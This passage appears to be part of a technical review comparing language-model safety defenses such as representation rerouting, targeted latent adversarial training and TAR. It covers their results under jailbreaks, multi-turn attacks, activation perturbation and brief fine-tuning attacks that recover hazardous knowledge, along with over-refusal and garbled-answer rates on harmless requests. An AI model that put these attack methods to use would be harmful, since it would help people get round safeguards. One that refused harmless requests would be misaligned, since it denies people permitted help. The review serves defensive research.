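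The paper's limit of 16 fine-tuning steps is not quite accurate. The team's list of settings includes four runs of 25 or 50 steps, so some of the largest recoveries may have taken more steps than the paper states. The single-step result does not depend on those runs. Either way, fine-tuning required far less computation than the text attacks that use gradients. The team counts at most 16 forward passes for fine-tuning, compared with 2,560 to 25,600 for those attacks.

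TAR was the exception, since no attack in the main results raised its WMDP score above 0.36, and only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised it by more than 10 points. (These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a rise from 0.28 to 0.36 is only 8 points.) But TAR also reduced the MT-Bench score from 7.8 out of ten to 1.2, and the model's text was often not fluent. Its low WMDP score may therefore reflect general damage as much as successful unlearning, and Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for this reason.

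O'Brien and colleagues point out that TAR is similar to RR with LAT, differing mainly in that its simulated attacker changes the model's weights rather than its activations. They left TAR out of their experiments because training it took a lot of compute and was delicate. They attacked their models by perturbing activations, which LAT trains a model to resist. On multiple-choice questions, RR with LAT resisted these attacks better than filtering the pretraining data did, but it did worse on the cloze version. Filtering worked better against fine-tuning on hazardous text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models that relied on defenses added after pretraining.

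O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good hazardous text. Creating the WMDP collection and its questions cost more than $200,000, even though it contains fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Later tests of TAR have also had mixed results. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), it held up better than SEAM, a newer defense, but the attacks still succeeded on 9% to 62% of harmful requests. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that standardizes such tests, re-implements seven defenses, including TAR but not RR or targeted LAT.

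### What tampering reveals about text attacks

Che and colleagues argue that a company that keeps its model's weights private has reason to test the model by tampering with it, even though users can send only text. Nobody can try every possible text, so the worst answer that a search finds is only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. Tampering can bring out knowledge that a better text attack might reach later.

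Their results partly support this. For each model, they compared the more successful of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five text attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. When they repeated the comparison with a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, whose details most of the researchers did not know, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. A developer could therefore use the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown text attack might achieve.

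For RR, however, this estimate is too cautious to be very useful. Fine-tuning and the other tampering attacks suggest that an attacker could recover 40 points, but the best text attack recovered 2. Either much stronger text attacks on RR remain undiscovered, or the knowledge is present in a form that text can hardly reach. The benchmark cannot show which is true.

Milder tampering gave a better indication of which models were more vulnerable. Models that were easier to attack by perturbing activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text also tended to be easier to attack with text. In a statistical summary of all eleven attacks, three dimensions captured 89% of the variation between models, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. This evidence is weaker than 65 models would normally provide, because 64 of them are successive checkpoints from eight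 training runs.

The relationship also weakened when the team changed the test. WMDP scores correlated with scores on the institute's own biology evaluation (r = 0.64), but the results of most forms of tampering on WMDP added little to what the WMDP score alone predicted about a model's performance on that evaluation. Tampering with a model on one set of questions may therefore not reveal its weaknesses on another.

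### The public models under jailbreaks

The jailbreak part of the benchmark comes closest to a direct test of RR against targeted LAT. Che and colleagues ran the same classes of attack on nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Four of these were the original model, the RR model from Zou and colleagues, and two models from Sheshadri and colleagues, one with LAT and one with refusal training alone. The other five were a TAR model, three more refusal-trained models, and one that its developer had trained to comply with any request. They graded the answers with StrongREJECT.

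Every safety-tuned model failed against at least one attack. Fine-tuning, which took at most 16 steps and 64 examples, was among the most effective. It did better than the best of the five text attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model trained to comply with every request, which had little refusal left to remove. With only nine models, the team found no clear sign that the models most vulnerable to tampering were also the most vulnerable to text attacks.

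Multi-turn attacks were also effective. Cascade, a private automated attack from Haize Labs, was as serious a threat to these models as fine-tuning, and its success correlated with that of tampering. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of over 70% for human attackers against defenses with reported single-digit rates under automated attacks.

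Che and colleagues do not rank RR and LAT from these tests, and the design would make a ranking hard to interpret. They built most of the attacks using examples of compliance from Sheshadri and colleagues' data. They set aside examples for this purpose, but the attacks were still closer to the harmful answers that the LAT model had learned to resist than to anything in RR's training. The two public models also differ in more than the method, since each team chose its own harmful examples and harmless data.

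## Replications by other teams in 2026

In 2026, two teams retrained these defenses instead of using the public models. One trained both LAT and RR on four models, and the other trained only RR. Each team needed baselines for a new method, so neither tried to reproduce the original experiments exactly. Both teams' RR models produced a lot of garbled text.

### Both methods on four models

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, of Apple and ETH Zurich, report the wider comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They trained two sizes of Google's Gemma-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with LAT and RR. Their own defense, CC-Delta, adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs, without changing the weights. The developer can choose the vector's strength.

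The team applied twelve fixed jailbreaks to 404 harmful requests, which gave 4,848 test prompts. Six put the request unchanged inside a template, such as an instruction to play an amoral character. The other six rewrite the request, for example by splitting up sensitive words or appealing to an expert's authority. A thirteenth attack, PAIR, adapts to each model, but the team does not give exact PAIR scores for LAT or RR.

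The safety score is 100 minus the average score from two StrongREJECT graders, which rate how harmful an answer is. Utility is the average of three scores:

- MMLU, the test of general knowledge.
- IFEval, a test of whether the model follows instructions such as a word limit.
- Fluency, for which a language model rates how clear and grammatical the answers are.

All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

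| Model | Defense | Safety | Utility | Fluency | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 53.9 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 65.7 | 56.8 |
| | LAT | 91.3 | 65.5 | 95.2 | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| | RR | 83.2 | 34.6 | 0.9 | 46.3 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 56.2 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 81.1 | 72.3 |
| | LAT | 99.3 | 60.8 | 86.1 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| | RR | 87.4 | 36.8 | 3.3 | 35.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.5 | 84.2 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 68.2 |
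| | LAT | 99.8 | 35.9 | 31.6 | 17.4 | 58.7 |
| | RR | 74.3 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 85.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 53.3 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 80.2 | 74.3 |
| | LAT | 79.5 | 83.1 | 100.0 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| | RR | 86.2 | 50.7 | 1.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 |

LAT made every model except Qwen safer than RR did. Its best result was arguably still on Qwen, where safety rose by 26 points and utility fell by less than two. On Llama-3.1, LAT stopped nearly every attack but left the model hardly able to follow instructions.

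In Assogba and colleagues' results, CC-Delta at full strength scored 98.9 or more for safety on all four models, well above LAT on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen. This contradicts their statement that LAT reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta on the three models other than Llama-3.1. But at full strength, CC-Delta's fluency was between 0 and 20, so the model was of little use. When the team limited CC-Delta to a loss of ten points on any utility score, its safety was 63 to 74, below LAT's on every model. LAT therefore compares well when the model must keep some utility, although LAT itself met the ten-point limit only on Qwen.

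The team cautions that the comparison is uneven because LAT and RR used their original datasets, which contain roughly twice as much data as CC-Delta used.

### Fluency on harmful requests

RR's fluency scores are near zero on three of the four models, partly because the judge rated answers to the original harmful requests, without a jailbreak, and RR is designed to garble harmful answers. This is still a drawback, because the user gets gibberish instead of a clear refusal. The scores don't measure how RR affects answers to harmless requests.

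The ranking changes when fluency is left out, with RR scoring higher than LAT on the average of IFEval and MMLU for all four models. The gap is less than a point on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen, about 5 points on Gemma-2-9B, and about 39 on Llama-3.1. Because IFEval contains harmless requests, RR's IFEval losses of 19 and 46 points on the two Gemma models are real damage to ordinary use. On Qwen, RR lost only 3 points.

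The choice of training data may explain why RR garbled refusals on some models and not on Llama-3.1. Zou and colleagues took steps to preserve refusals in Llama-3's training data but not in Mistral's. Assogba and colleagues used the loss weight from the Llama-3 recipe (α = 10) for Llama-3.1 and the one from the Mistral recipe (α = 5) for the other three models. If they assigned the training data in the same way, RR training on Gemma and Qwen would have rerouted the activations behind refusals as well. Assogba and colleagues describe their data too briefly to confirm this.

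On Llama-3.1, by contrast, RR preserved everything else but reduced the average harmfulness score by only about a fifth, from 32.5 to 25.7. Zou and colleagues had cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3 by 90%. The two results use different attacks and measures, and half of the new attacks reword the request, which RR was already weak against. Even so, such a small reduction suggests that the training did not work as intended.

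### Settings that did not carry over

Assogba and colleagues trained models with both methods for 500 steps. For RR, this was more than three times the original 150, because preliminary runs suggested that these models needed longer training than Zou and colleagues had claimed. They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 in every model, although the models differ in depth. Layer 20 is about halfway through Gemma-2-9B and three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B.

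Neither training length nor layer position explains the results well. Llama-3.1 was trained with the largest loss weight and the highest learning rate, yet representation rerouting changed it least. Fluency collapsed in both Gemma models, even though the layers were at different relative depths.

For LAT, the team perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a bound of ε = 6. Sheshadri and colleagues had perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The team also used a different loss, which subtracts the loss on the harmful answer from the loss on the harmless one. The subtracted term rewards the model without limit for making the harmful answer less likely. If training reduces that answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0000000001, the loss falls by another 18.4, compared with about 0.01 in Sheshadri and colleagues' version. The model can therefore keep lowering its loss by distorting its output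 long after it has stopped complying. Unlike Sheshadri and colleagues' version, the team's loss also has no term for harmless requests.

Either difference could account for the poor IFEval scores, but neither explains why Qwen did not score poorly too. Perhaps this is because models differ in the typical length of their activations, so a perturbation of length 6 may be severe in one model and mild in another. A team applying LAT to a new model would have to tune the bound again, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for each of their experiments.

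### Garbled answers to harmless requests

Wertheizer and colleagues measured garbling where it most affects ordinary users. To compare with their own defense, AnchorRep, they retrained four others on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B: RR, RMU, the triplet loss from Simko and colleagues, and RepBend, which also trains on hidden activations.

They sent each model the 1,320 requests in OR-Bench Hard, which are harmless but look harmful, and counted the share of garbled answers. They call this the benign garble rate. A small classifier flags an answer if it is more than 85% confident that the text is gibberish. Simpler rules catch other cases:

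- Common words such as "the" make up less than 8% of the text.
- A single token makes up more than a quarter of it.
- A string of ten characters occurs at least 15 times.

Text that looks like computer code skips the classifier, which might otherwise mistake it for gibberish. The team also checked flagged answers by hand and found real failures, such as "I'm" repeated over and over.

Counting refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" misses these failures. When the team asked the Mistral RR model how to construct a compelling fictional narrative, it answered with "reverse reverse pink pink" and more of the same, which counts as a success because it contains no refusal.

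The table shows how misleading this can be. The refusal and garble columns are percentages of the OR-Bench requests, and the GCG column is the success rate of attacks optimized on the model itself.

| Defense | Llama-3: refused | Llama-3: garbled | Llama-3: MT-Bench | Mistral: GCG | Mistral: refused | Mistral: garbled | Mistral: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 0 | 6.42 | 77 | 22.1 | 0 | 6.38 |
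| RR | 17.4 | 77.1 | 6.24 | 2 | 19.7 | 22.1 | 6.37 |
| RMU | 66.0 | 0.1 | 6.44 | 73 | 22.3 | 0.4 | 6.29 |
| RepBend | 75.2 | 0.1 | 6.23 | 3 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 6.31 |
| Triplet loss | 64.8 | 28.4 | 6.36 | 5 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 4.02 |
| AnchorRep | 58.3 | 0 | 6.53 | 2 | 26.2 | 0 | 6.33 |

RR turned most of Llama-3's unnecessary refusals, and most of its useful answers, into gibberish, so its over-refusal rate fell from 66.0% to 17.4%. Assuming no answer was counted as both a refusal and gibberish, the RR model answered only 5.5% of the requests properly, compared with 34% for the original.

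RR's garble rate on Mistral is less certain. Wertheizer and colleagues report 22.1% in their main results but 83.1% beside their examples of failures. The lower figure is identical to the undefended Mistral's refusal rate, so it may be a copying error.

RR's MT-Bench scores barely changed, even on Llama-3. MT-Bench consists of 80 ordinary tasks such as writing, math and coding, and few of them are close to a harmful subject. The damage was concentrated in requests that resemble harmful ones, so a standard ability test would not detect it.

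### An inflated score for the public RR model

Wertheizer and colleagues retrained RR partly because the public Llama-3 version had an unexpectedly high MT-Bench score. Safety training normally lowers this score a little, but the public version scored 7.20, compared with 6.44 for the undefended model in the same session.

The RR model gained the extra points because it often failed to stop at the end of its turn. A chat model ends its turn by producing a special token, but the public RR model's settings replace that token with one that marks the end of a whole text. In 75% of its answers, the model ran past the end of its turn and continued the conversation with itself. In one coding task, the RR model and the original model wrote the same code, but the RR model then added several invented turns praising its answer. The grader gave the RR model 9 out of 10 and the original model 5.

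The grader was the undefended Llama-3-8B, and models this small are especially prone to scoring longer answers higher. The public model's first answers were 58% longer on average than the original's. The retrained version kept the correct token, never produced overlong answers of this kind, and scored 6.24.

This casts doubt on any comparison that used the public model's MT-Bench score to show that RR does not reduce performance, but it does not affect the evidence that RR resists attacks. Zou and colleagues themselves reported a slight fall in the score, under a different grading setup.

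### Why the retrained models garbled so much

One explanation is that RR's loss does not specify where activations should move, so they can end up in a state that later layers cannot turn into coherent text. Assogba and colleagues describe the effect similarly. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one has similar activations, so the same training can garble the answer to it.

The other explanation is that the new teams did not reproduce the original training. Wertheizer and colleagues kept the 150 steps but listed target layers 18 to 30, whereas Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20. They also trained every defense on examples from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, instead of the data Zou and colleagues assembled.

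Their experiments with AnchorRep show that the data can matter a great deal. That method also needs examples of harmless requests that look harmful, so that it learns to leave them alone. When the team took these from WildGuardMix instead of XSTest, with every other setting the same, Mistral's garble rate rose from 0% to 29%. They suggest that the WildGuardMix examples have activations too close to those of harmful requests to protect the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their retain set. The learning rate was just as important. At the rate that suited most models, AnchorRep garbled 30% to 100% of Mistral's harmless answers, and dividing the rate by four eliminated the problem.

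The change of layers is a less likely cause. When the team applied AnchorRep's loss to early layers, the model produced garbled text. With later layers, its ordinary answers were preserved, but more attacks succeeded. RR may respond differently because it acts on several layers at once.

The objective must still matter, because RepBend trained on the same data and caused almost no garbling on Llama-3. RMU caused very little garbling on either model, but it left Mistral nearly as vulnerable as before, with 73% of GCG attacks succeeding. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, RMU had given Mistral a lower average attack success rate than RR. With the new settings, it apparently changed the model too little to have much effect on either robustness or garbling.

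The most plausible explanation is that RR tends to garble its responses to borderline requests, and that the choice of retain data determines how often. This would also fit the original result of less than a 1% loss on standard tests, which contain few such requests. A simple check would be to measure how often the public RR model garbles its responses on OR-Bench Hard.

The comparison also favors AnchorRep, because Wertheizer and colleagues tuned it separately for each model after an extensive search, while the other defenses mostly ran with their published settings. Changing any one of AnchorRep's loss weights on Mistral caused over-refusal, garbling or a drop in general ability. The triplet loss was also sensitive to its settings on Mistral, where the defaults in the released code garbled every harmless answer and the settings in the paper garbled a third.

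### Other side-by-side comparisons

Yi and colleagues had already run both methods on Llama-3-8B in 2025, as baselines for LATPC. On their 130 harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the undefended model refused 10.0%, the RR model 13.3% and the targeted LAT model 44.6%. RR's apparent advantage may partly reflect garbled text, which the team could have missed here too because they sorted answers only into refusals and direct answers. They left out RR's attack success rates because its answers to jailbreaks were often repetitive or meaningless. Both models kept their general knowledge, scoring 61.2% (RR) and 62.2% (LAT) on MMLU, against 62.6% for the original.

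Their results also show that LAT's robustness can depend heavily on which requests are tested. Compared with the undefended model, targeted LAT reduced an adaptive attack's success rate from 91.8% to 12.9% on requests from HarmBench, but only from 76.0% to 67.0% on those from AdvBench.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports the least favorable result for RR. On 100 GCG prompts, the undefended Llama-3 gave safe answers 84% of the time and the RR model only 65%. No other study has found that RR makes a model less safe under GCG. The paper wrongly says that RR moves activations toward a preset refusal direction and that LAT stands for "Linear Adversarial Training". Given these errors and the small number of prompts, the result is weak evidence against either method.

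Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, object to RR's gibberish on practical grounds, since many applications need a clear and prompt refusal. Their alternative, DeepRefusal, keeps the idea of training under altered activations but replaces LAT's search with a fixed operation. At randomly chosen layers and tokens, it removes the part of the activation h that lies along the refusal direction r̂:

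$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} h)$$

If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), removing the component along r̂ from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 0). For the activation (4, 3), that component is 4.8 and removing it leaves (1.12, −0.84). The model must learn to refuse without the signal it normally relies on. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to break off and refuse. Xie and colleagues report that this training cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families. Unlike RR and targeted LAT, it directly trains the model to refuse coherently in the middle of an answer.
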